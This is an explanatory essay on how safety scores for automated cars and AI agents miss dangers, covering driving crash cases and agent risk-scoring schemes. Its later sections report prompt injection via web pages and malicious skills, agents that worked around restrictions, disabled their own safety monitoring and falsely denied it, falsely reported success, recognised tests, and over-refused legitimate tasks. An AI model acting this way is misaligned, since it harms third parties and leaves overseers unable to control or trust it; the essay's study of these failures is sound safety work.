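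California still has a good reason to count hard braking. The Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also describes a federal investigation of Cruise for braking too hard, which ended in 2024 after a software recall. The rule requires companies to report what triggered each event, so the regulator can distinguish a car that braked for a child from one that braked for no reason, which a simple count would not allow.

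### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla gave its customers a similar incentive in 2021, when it introduced a Safety Score from 0 to 100 and used it to decide who could try a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The original formula calculated a predicted collision rate from five quantities: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns, close following, and how often the car switched off Autopilot because the driver had ignored warnings. Braking counted as hard above 0.3 g, or about 2.9 m/s².

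The formula did not include traffic lights. If a light turns yellow when a driver is 50 m away and travelling at 20 m/s, stopping in time requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, which lowers the score. Driving through does not lower the score, even if the light is red by the time the car reaches it. Some drivers reported running lights to avoid the braking penalty.

These reports are better evidence of gaming than anything known about the disengagement counts, because the drivers described their own motives. But they are anecdotes, so they don't show how many drivers did the same. Other drivers may have started leaving larger gaps to protect their scores, which would have made them safer. Only a comparison of crash rates with and without the score could show which effect was larger.

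## Dangerous behaviour that the measures do not register

Safety measures can miss dangerous behaviour even when nobody is gaming them. Time-to-collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET) and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) all use the positions and speeds of road users, so errors in those inputs make the results wrong. There may also be nothing to calculate if the danger doesn't come from two road users getting too close.

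### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor faults.

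The software sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The woman's class kept changing but was never "pedestrian", because the software's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

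| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
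| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software lost the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane with each change. A time to collision (TTC) based on its predictions would have been infinite until about 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the lane.

A correct track would have given a very different TTC. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m from the point of collision and moving at 20 m/s. If the software had predicted that she would keep walking, TTC would have been about 3.7 seconds, and braking at 2.7 m/s² from then would have stopped the car in time. RSS needs her sideways speed rather than a predicted path, but the software could not work out that speed because it had just discarded her tracking history. If the software had treated her as stationary, her sideways distance would have counted as safe under RSS until she had almost reached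 the lane. PET would have had no value because the car hit her.

The software also restricted braking once it had detected the emergency, because Uber wanted to prevent hard braking for false alarms. If avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the car suppressed its braking for one second without alerting the safety driver. If it still could not avoid a crash within those limits, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

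With these limits, the software had to predict the woman's path early for the car to stop in time. Deceleration that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. A car that builds up its braking this slowly needs about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would have been early enough, but at that moment the software predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane.

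Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber reported that its revised software, which keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

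The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber's earlier incidents gave little warning of the software fault. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

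### Tracking errors in TTC and PET

Poor tracking hid a danger in Tempe, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues with video from a moving car, it mostly created false ones. Even after the researchers had corrected the tracks, the tracker with the fewest false encounters found 966 with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, when the true number was 80. In a recording of a traffic jam, where no encounter had a TTC that low, the three trackers found between 200 and 592.

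The errors also varied between recordings, so they would not cancel out in a ranking of junctions. Each tracker's median TTC was much the same whether the true median indicated safe or dangerous traffic, so a city that used the trackers would learn little about which junction was worst.

Better tracking did not guarantee a more accurate count either. CenterTrack followed cars and pedestrians far more accurately than the other two methods, and its TTC values were slightly closer to the true ones. But after correction it still gave 1,496 encounters below 1.5 seconds, compared with 966 for the tracker that was worst at following cars. All three methods date from 2023 or earlier, and fixed roadside cameras may give better results than a camera on a moving car.

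The experiment did not cover PET, but position errors change PET just as moving the boundary of the shared patch does, and they matter most for slow pedestrians. If separate cameras with clocks half a second apart record the two road users, a PET of 0.8 seconds becomes 0.3 or 1.3 seconds, and the higher value would pass a 1-second threshold. If the tracker joins the departing car and the arriving pedestrian into one track, only one road user is left and there is no PET.

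Salah and colleagues warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for judging conflicts. They favour roadside lidar, which measures distance directly with laser pulses, but only if its noisy position data are filtered. Heavy rain, fog and snow shorten the lidar's range.

### Hidden pedestrians and flooded roads

Even a perfect tracker can follow only what its sensors detect. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that she got out of the last of five cars queuing in the oncoming lane and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but still hit her. The NTSB says she reported minor injuries.

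TTC could not be calculated until she came out from behind the SUV, because the car had no position or speed for her before then. If she was 2 m from the car's path at that point and running at 3 m/s, TTC would have started at about 0.7 seconds, in which time the car would cover 5.1 m. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 5.6 m to stop from 17 mph. The car could have stopped in time only if it had approached the queue more slowly, before TTC had any value. The RSS rule on limited visibility would require the lower speed only if the developer had assumed that a hidden child might run that fast.

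A vehicle can also hide one road user from another. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which 54 people crossed a two-lane road. Automated trucks or cars in the near lane stopped for them, while another automated car approached in the far lane at 50 km/h. The trucks made people more cautious but also blocked their view, which increased the risk in the far lane.

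A stopped truck is not approaching anyone, so its own TTC is infinite and it keeps every RSS distance. The danger is that the car in the next lane will hit the pedestrian. An assessment of the truck's own encounters would record only that it had stopped correctly, so Ye and colleagues calculated a separate measure for each lane.

Some hazards don't involve a second road user. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road, where it might lose control. TTC and PET are undefined for a car alone on a flooded road, and RSS sets safe distances only from other road users. By 20 April Waymo had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy.

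### Harm after the first impact

Some harm happens after the collision these measures are meant to prevent. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise told regulators that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact.

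When a car drags a person trapped under it, the gap between them is already zero, so time-to-collision (TTC) can't fall any further. Post-encroachment time (PET) is undefined while the car and the person occupy the same patch of road. In a composite score such as NAVSIM's, the collision term sets the whole score to zero at first contact, so a car that then stayed still would score the same as one that dragged the person.

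Measures of crash severity can miss the dragging too. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulated crashes into four levels by the difference in speed at impact, so any dragging that follows does not affect the level.

The RSS duty to stay stopped until the gap is safe applies here, because a gap of zero is never safe. It would have kept the Cruise car stationary only if the car's software had registered that the pedestrian was there.

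### Passing stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its whole left side while children were getting off on the right. US drivers must stay stopped for such a bus because a child may cross the road.

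Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, some cars stopping for a bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and stated that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had worked throughout.

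A car can commit a serious offence here even if its sensors work and it hits nothing. TTC is infinite because the bus is stationary and the car passes it in another lane. If no child crosses, there is no PET, and if a child crosses ten seconds after the car has gone, PET is ten seconds, which counts as normal. The RSS rule on limited visibility may not register the offence either. At 5 mph, a car with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s² can stop in about 1.7 m, so it could pass the bus and still satisfy a reasonable version of that rule.

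The first NAVSIM score could favour passing the bus. If the reference planner drove past, a car that waited would score 0.58, while a car that also drove past without coming close to anybody would score 1. The second version of the score has a gate for red traffic lights but none for a bus's stop arm.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. According to Education Week (2026), the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the December recall. The NTSB had also opened an investigation by then.

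The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a violation on 12 January. A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The software had stopped for the bus, so better driving software alone might not have prevented this violation. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March.

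On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing. The article gives 19 violations for Austin and six for Atlanta. The Austin figure is probably out of date, since NHTSA had already cited 19 when it asked Waymo whether it planned a recall.

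Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report on the incidents to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

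Human drivers break this rule too. Five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident, one of them directly behind the Waymo car. We can't tell from the number of violations whether Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more often than people do, because we would also need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

### Blocking the road

The feature behind the school-bus violations had a sensible purpose, because a stopped car can cause harm. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports that Cruise cars blocked junctions in San Francisco and severely disrupted traffic. The city's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in its crews' way.

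A stationary car scores well on nearly every proximity measure. Its TTC is infinite because it isn't approaching anyone, and so is the TTC of the drivers behind it once they have stopped. PET has no value because the car never leaves the spot it occupies. RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. If a fire engine has to wait behind the car for three minutes, none of these values changes, although someone could die because of the delay.

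California's new reporting rules cover the longest blockages, which end only when a person moves the car. Counting every stationary minute would include too much, because a car waiting for a school bus should be stationary.

### Autoware at Mcity

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, free driving software that is popular with researchers, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town for automated vehicles. The software was too cautious in some situations and crashed often in others.

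The first part resembles a driving test of 14 skills ("behavioural competencies"), including following another car, turning left across traffic and stopping for pedestrians. For the cases in which a car cuts in, the researchers took distances and speeds from 11,701 real cut-ins and graded them by the braking needed to avoid a collision. The hardest cases needed braking that fewer than 1% of the human drivers had used. Autoware drove each case three times and failed the skill if it crashed even once.

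It passed six skills and failed eight:

| Failed skill | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that enters the lane | 71% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Responding to a vehicle turning right | 3% |
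| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

In most of the skills it passed, Autoware was over-cautious. On 81% of runs it reacted too strongly to a car cutting in, and on 67% it kept too far from a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane. At crosswalks it usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path, and PET was below 1 second on only 6 of 150 runs. The exceptions were traffic lights, which it handled normally every time, and encounters with a vehicle drifting into its lane from the side, where it drove aggressively on about half of the runs.

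Autoware had a collision on 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. PET measured only at crosswalks would miss these collisions and make the software look like an unusually careful driver. Poor detection can't explain the collisions, because the researchers bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users.

The second part measures a crash rate over whole laps of the town. The researchers first built simulated traffic that crashes 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in real data on human drivers in Michigan. They then made the other vehicles behave dangerously much more often, and corrected for this when counting crashes. If reckless merging becomes 1,000 times as common, for example, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000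 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

The laps also exposed three faults. In one, another car sometimes edged slightly into Autoware's way as it entered a small roundabout. Autoware planned a new path around the car, which triggered an error and left Autoware's vehicle stuck. A proximity measure would have missed this fault because the vehicle kept its distance and stopped. The fault occurred only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other, so a fixed set of test cases could easily have missed it too. The developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

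The second fault caused crashes. When Autoware had right of way in a roundabout, it did not respond to an aggressive driver approaching from the side until that driver was already in its path. TTC based on straight-line motion may not detect this danger until late, because both cars are on curved paths. Under RSS, the other driver would be responsible for failing to give way, but Autoware would also have had to brake if there was still room.

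In the third case, Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped, blocking the traffic behind it. Its prediction software ignores traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive straight through a red light. TTC calculated from that prediction would have given a false alarm, and TTC calculated from the cars' later movements would have shown no danger. Neither value would have shown that Autoware was blocking traffic.

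On a real test track, Autoware drove a Lincoln among simulated vehicles. One simulated vehicle ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed down but still collided with it. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving passed all ten of its test cases, which used a dummy vehicle and a dummy child. With so few cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi system, and Liu, Wang and colleagues say that it may not match Waymo's. Its crash rate applies only to daytime driving in good weather on roads with a 30 mph limit, and excludes any crashes that perception errors would have caused. The result is therefore of little use for judging the safety of commercial fleets, but it does show that large safety margins in one type of encounter are weak evidence of safety in another.

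### Whether the measures were meant to cover all this

The defence that each measure suits only certain encounters also applies to these cases. Enforcing traffic law and finding a person under a car are tasks for other tools, and a measure that covered everything would be hard to interpret.

This defence works well for emergency braking systems, which have one task. Volvo's simulation suggests that such a system could have prevented the death in Tempe or at least made the impact much slower. The defence also works reasonably well for ranking junctions, because a city can combine conflict counts with crash records and complaints from residents. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests leave out congestion and include only one skill based on a traffic signal, and they call for separate tests of traffic law and congestion.

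Saying that a score was never meant to cover a behaviour is a weaker defence when the score stands for the quality of a whole driving system. NAVSIM's score may never have been meant to cover stopped school buses, but training a planner to raise it still rewards driving past them.

Leaving a hazard for other tools to detect is reasonable only if somebody uses those tools. In the school-bus cases, Waymo's monitoring found the first known violation, and NHTSA treated the behaviour as a defect although nobody had been hurt. But the violations in Austin after the recall became known because the school district had cameras on its buses.

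## Risk scores for AI agents and what driving can teach about them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. It uses other programs, called tools, to read files, run code, send messages or make payments. Companies that use agents have started giving them risk scores, for some of the same reasons that engineers score driving. They want to find risks before serious harm occurs, and they have to decide which agents, tools or actions to check first.

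### Capability and present danger

A risk score can describe what an agent could do or what it is doing now. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls these capability risk and activation risk. A tool that runs commands on a computer has the same capability every time, whether an agent uses it to list the user's files, which is harmless, or to collect passwords and send them to a stranger. An agent might send the passwords because a web page it has just read contained hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

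Driving has the same distinction. A loaded lorry can do more damage than a small car, but its weight doesn't show whether it is about to hit anyone. Time-to-collision (TTC) can, at least in some encounters. A developer can calculate a capability score before release and keep it until somebody changes the agent. An activation score has to be calculated before each action, so time is limited, as it is for a measure that triggers emergency braking.

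### Scoring permissions, tools and autonomy

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) score an agent's capability from a written record of what it may do. They modelled the record on the software bill of materials, a list of components that buyers can check for known flaws. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has six inputs: how far the agent can act without approval, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, how long it keeps memories, and how weak its controls are. A lack of logs, approval steps or an emergency stop counts as weak controls. The paper does not give the weights of the inputs.

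Thirteen open-source agents averaged 53.5, and the highest, AutoGPT, scored 71. Dutta and Moharir then scored the same agents with a second formula. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only 6 of the 13 agents. Because both formulas score the same declared agents, even perfect agreement would have shown consistency rather than accuracy. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide what to review first and say that it is not a safety certificate.

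They also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool or switching off logging, and their software identified every one. This shows that the software detects recorded changes, but it would not detect a tool that nobody had declared.

A score that simply adds up tools can rank an agent with many harmless tools above one with a few dangerous ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial institutions, limit this effect with a cap:

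R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

Here I is the possible impact of an error, from 1 to 10, and A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the total points for the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, if it only reads internal data, and 5 points, if it has irreversible effects, such as executing a trade. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top risk tier, and those below 15.2 are in the bottom one. An agent with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2. Without the weights and the cap, it would score 32.

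Adding tools can raise an agent's tier under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, although they say it never can. One agent in their sample has an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3, which gives it 12.6 points and puts it in the bottom tier. Sixteen read-only tools would raise its score to 15.8, in the middle tier. Their proof shows only that tools contribute at most 8 points, which is too few to reach the middle tier without points from impact and autonomy.

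OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, scores individual flaws in an agent rather than the whole agent. It released version 0.8 of its scheme, AIVSS, in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × (F/10) × T) × M

B is the flaw's severity on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover its autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, ability to change identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 if protection is weak, 0.83 if it is partial and 0.67 if it is strong.

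In an example from OWASP, the agent around a flaw raises the flaw's score from 2.1 ("low") to 7.1 ("high"). With T at 0.97 and weak protection, an F of 6.5 produces that increase: 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, because fixing the flaw would leave most of the risk in place.

Strong protection multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw can then score above 6.7, which is "medium". OWASP describes the CVSS severity as a floor, but a flaw with a CVSS severity of 9.5 can end up scoring almost three points lower. OWASP's contributors agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value and intend to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

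### A worked score for one skill

A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. OpenClaw, an open platform for agents, has more than 60,000 skills, and one group of attackers placed 1,184 malicious ones in its marketplace. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Skill Agentic Risk Score to help find malicious skills. A language model reads a skill's instructions, code and settings and gives it five ratings from 0 to 3.

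| Rating | What a 3 means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk (F) | user text goes unfiltered into the agent's instructions | 2 |
| Data gravity (D) | the skill handles health records, private keys or payment details | 1.5 |
| Action irreversibility (I) | its effects are permanent, such as deletions, payments or sent messages | 1.5 |
| Blast radius (B) | an attack could affect outside systems or third parties | 2 |
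| Chain amplification (C) | it makes other skills much more dangerous | 2 |

The score is

(2F + 1.5D + 1.5I + 2B + 2C) / 2.7

The weights add up to 9, so the highest possible sum is 27, and dividing by 2.7 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 10. A score below 4 means "benign", 4 to 6.9 means "suspicious", and 7 or more means "malicious". Hossain and colleagues test suspicious skills in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the skills can do no real damage. They confirm a skill as malicious only if the sandbox test produces evidence of harm.

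Suppose a skill permanently deletes public files and is rated 0 on everything except irreversibility. Its score is 1.5 × 3 / 2.7, or 1.7, which counts as benign. The average ratings of the 22 harmless skills in the study also give a score of 1.7.

| Ratings | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for irreversibility, 0 for the rest | 1.7 | benign |
| 3 for irreversibility and data, 0 for the rest | 3.3 | benign |
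| 1 for everything | 3.3 | benign |
| 3 for irreversibility and data, 1 for chain amplification, 0 for the rest | 4.1 | suspicious |
| 2 for everything | 6.7 | suspicious |

A skill that makes payments from the user's card could have the ratings in the second row. It would get the same score as a skill with a slight weakness of every kind, and neither would go to the sandbox. Hossain and colleagues gave data and irreversibility lower weights because these make an attack worse but don't provide a way to attack. That is reasonable for a tool that looks for malicious skills, but it is a poor reason to let an agent use the payment skill unsupervised, because an agent can pay the wrong person without any attacker involved.

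In the main test, the system flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones. ClawScan, one of the scanners it was compared with, missed 16 of the 19 skills that relied on prompt injection. But the results depend heavily on which language model does the rating. With four different models, the average score ranged from 1.74 to 5.57, so changing the model can move a typical skill from suspicious to benign. The models found vulnerabilities in 35% to 95% of the skills. If these were the same 100 skills, the model at 95% must have found vulnerabilities in at least 17 of the harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining the ratings of several models.

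### Scoring the next action

STARS produces a score each time an agent is about to use a skill. Its capability part depends on the skill's permissions, description and source. Its activation part uses five signals: risky intent in the user's request, sensitive details in the planned action, untrustworthy output from earlier tools, risk that has built up during the task, and untrusted content that flows into a dangerous action. After rescaling both parts to run from 0 to 1, the default version combines them as

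risk = 0.55 × capability + 0.45 × activation

It allows actions that score below 0.10, blocks those at 0.70 or above, and sends the rest for confirmation or review. An action with the lowest capability score and the highest activation score gets 0.45, while one with the highest capability score and no sign of present danger gets 0.55. A powerful skill in harmless use therefore ranks above a weak skill in the most suspicious use, and the weak skill is never blocked automatically, however great the present danger.

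Zhang and colleagues tested STARS on 900 planned actions held out from its training and tuning. Half involved indirect prompt injection, a type of attack that was new to the system. Of these 450 actions, 164 were high-risk. A reviewer who checked the 45 highest-scoring actions would have found 25 high-risk ones, compared with about 16 in a random 45. In the other half, which contained familiar types of attack, the 45 highest-scoring actions included 9 of the 76 high-risk ones, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The capability score alone did about as well on this half.

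These results measure agreement with labels that the researchers constructed. Each action had a value of 0 if the right decision was to allow it, 0.5 if it was to review it and 1 if it was to block it. The target risk was a weighted average of this value (65%) and a rule-based estimate (35%). Zhang and colleagues had no independent judgments of how risky each action was, and they say the target is not the probability that an attack succeeds.

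They also compared two settings that ranked the actions equally well. On the prompt injection half, one setting caught 16% of the malicious actions, blocked no harmless ones and let the agent complete 89% of its tasks. The other caught 52% of the malicious actions, blocked 34% of the harmless ones and let the agent complete 51% of its tasks. A company that published only the quality of its ranking would leave out its choice of setting, which matters most to its users.

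Narayanan and Nagaraj watch for gradual change instead. Their software converts an agent's written reasoning into numbers, averages them over the last 100 tasks and measures the distance from the average of 500 approved test runs. An analyst might set the alarm threshold by splitting the 500 runs in half and measuring the distance between the two halves' averages. But an average of 100 runs varies more by chance than an average of 250, so this threshold is too strict. In a simulation, it flagged about 90% of high-risk agents that had not changed. Using the real sample sizes to set the threshold solved the problem, but this was tested only on simulated agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reached its answer.

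### Where the lessons from driving apply

Agent scores omit some kinds of bad behaviour, just as NAVSIM's score omits stopped school buses. In one of Hossain and colleagues' sandbox runs, a web-browsing skill reported success on all ten of its tasks although the program it needed wasn't installed. The researchers found these false reports by reading the logs, and none of the five ratings covers them.

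An agent can also get a low danger score by doing very little, as a car can while blocking the road. In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with 450 tasks that contained hidden instructions. They ran three models in each of three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 4.4% of the time, partly because its safeguards often refused or interrupted risky operations. The model completed 73% of its legitimate tasks in one harness but only 27% in another. The attack success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent ignored the hidden instructions and did its job or stopped working altogether.

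Caps and thresholds create ranges in which the danger can change without affecting the score. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's cap, four tools that can make irreversible trades count for 20 points, as do forty such tools and the 60 read-only tools in their own example. OWASP tells users to treat all scores within a severity band as equal, so a rise from 6.9 to 7.0 moves a flaw from medium to high, but a further rise to 8.9 makes no difference.

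Averages let good results offset bad ones, as they do across driving scenes. Kuang and colleagues sorted their attacks into 45 combinations of how the instructions reached the agent and what harm they were meant to cause. When the instructions arrived over the network and were meant to destroy something important, 17 of 30 attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. These were more than a quarter of the roughly 60 successful attacks on the model. OWASP warns users not to average its scores, because the difference between two scores has no fixed meaning.

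Wrong inputs undermine these scores as much as poor tracking undermines driving scores. AgentRiskBOM relies on accurate declarations, and the skill score relies on a language model that may misread the skill. A correct warning can also fail to reach the part of the system that acts. Hossain and colleagues tested a skill, supposedly for installing updates, that two scanners had already marked as suspicious. In their sandbox, the agent used it anyway and tried to install an unrelated trading program.

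The last parallel is that a score can lose its validity when a system is trained against it. Training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor instead of behaving well. The papers on AgentRiskBOM, STARS and the skill score don't test what happens when a developer trains an agent to lower its score, so agent scores have no equivalent yet of the before-and-after comparisons of driving planners. A score can also lose its validity when the supplier updates the underlying model. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after every update until it had passed its tests again.

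### Where the comparison fails

Driving measures rest on physics, so anyone who knows the gap and the closing speed can check a time-to-collision (TTC). AI agents have no comparable quantity that shrinks steadily as they approach harm. An email, for example, does no damage until the agent sends it, and may then do all its damage. An analyst therefore can't calculate how long a person has left to step in, as time-to-brake does for a driver. A risk score of 5 out of 10 also depends entirely on the weights somebody chose, while a required deceleration of 5 m/s² has a meaning outside the scoring system.

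Researchers also have little outcome data for checking those weights. Traffic engineers can compare near misses with years of police records, and they know how many miles people drove. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Nineteen cases are too few to fit a formula with five or ten inputs, and calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable actions that ended well. It isn't obvious how to count those actions, because a thousand file searches and a thousand bank transfers are not equal exposure to risk.

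An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed a security test, but more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, recognition of the test, or both. A car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on a road, so engineers measuring stopping distances seldom have to allow for the effect of being tested.

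Agents also face more deliberate opposition than automated cars do. Most drivers aren't trying to make an automated car crash, but someone who writes a malicious skill wants the agent to do harm and can learn how the score works. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their rating rules carries this risk.

### Two incidents from 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police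 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

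The public accounts of these events are too brief for a real test of whether a score for single actions would have flagged them, but applying the scoring rules by hand gives a rough answer. A skill that fills in web forms, for example, gets 3 for irreversibility because the skill score's rules treat sent messages as irreversible. If it also gets 2 for instruction fidelity, 1 for chain amplification and 0 for data, its total depends on the blast radius. The total is 3.9 (benign) if the rater considers only the user, and 6.1 (suspicious) if the rater considers third parties such as the police.

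Either way, the skill would get the same score for booking a library room. The tip was harmful because it was false and the site was real, and none of the five ratings covers either fact. A score like STARS would at least depend on the message's content, but sending a form is an ordinary action, so the score might have been low unless something in the request looked dangerous. Requiring a person to approve every message to an outside site would have given someone the chance to stop the tip, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless work. Anthropic instead restricted capability by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

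A score for single actions is more promising in the OpenAI cases. Agents should rarely need to change safety monitoring, so a company could require approval for every such change, regardless of the rest of the score. AgentRiskBOM's comparison of records would also detect disabled logging if the record matched the real settings. A check that relied on the agent's own account could have missed the change, because one agent denied making it.

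Working around a restriction is harder to detect from single actions, since each one may look harmless. In the sandbox run with the supposed update skill, the agent failed to install the trading program because it lacked administrator rights, then carried on for seven more minutes. A record of the whole sequence shows that the agent kept going after being refused. STARS includes a signal for risk that builds up over a task, which could help. But Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of context came from several signals together, so their results don't show how well that one works alone.

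### Teams of agents

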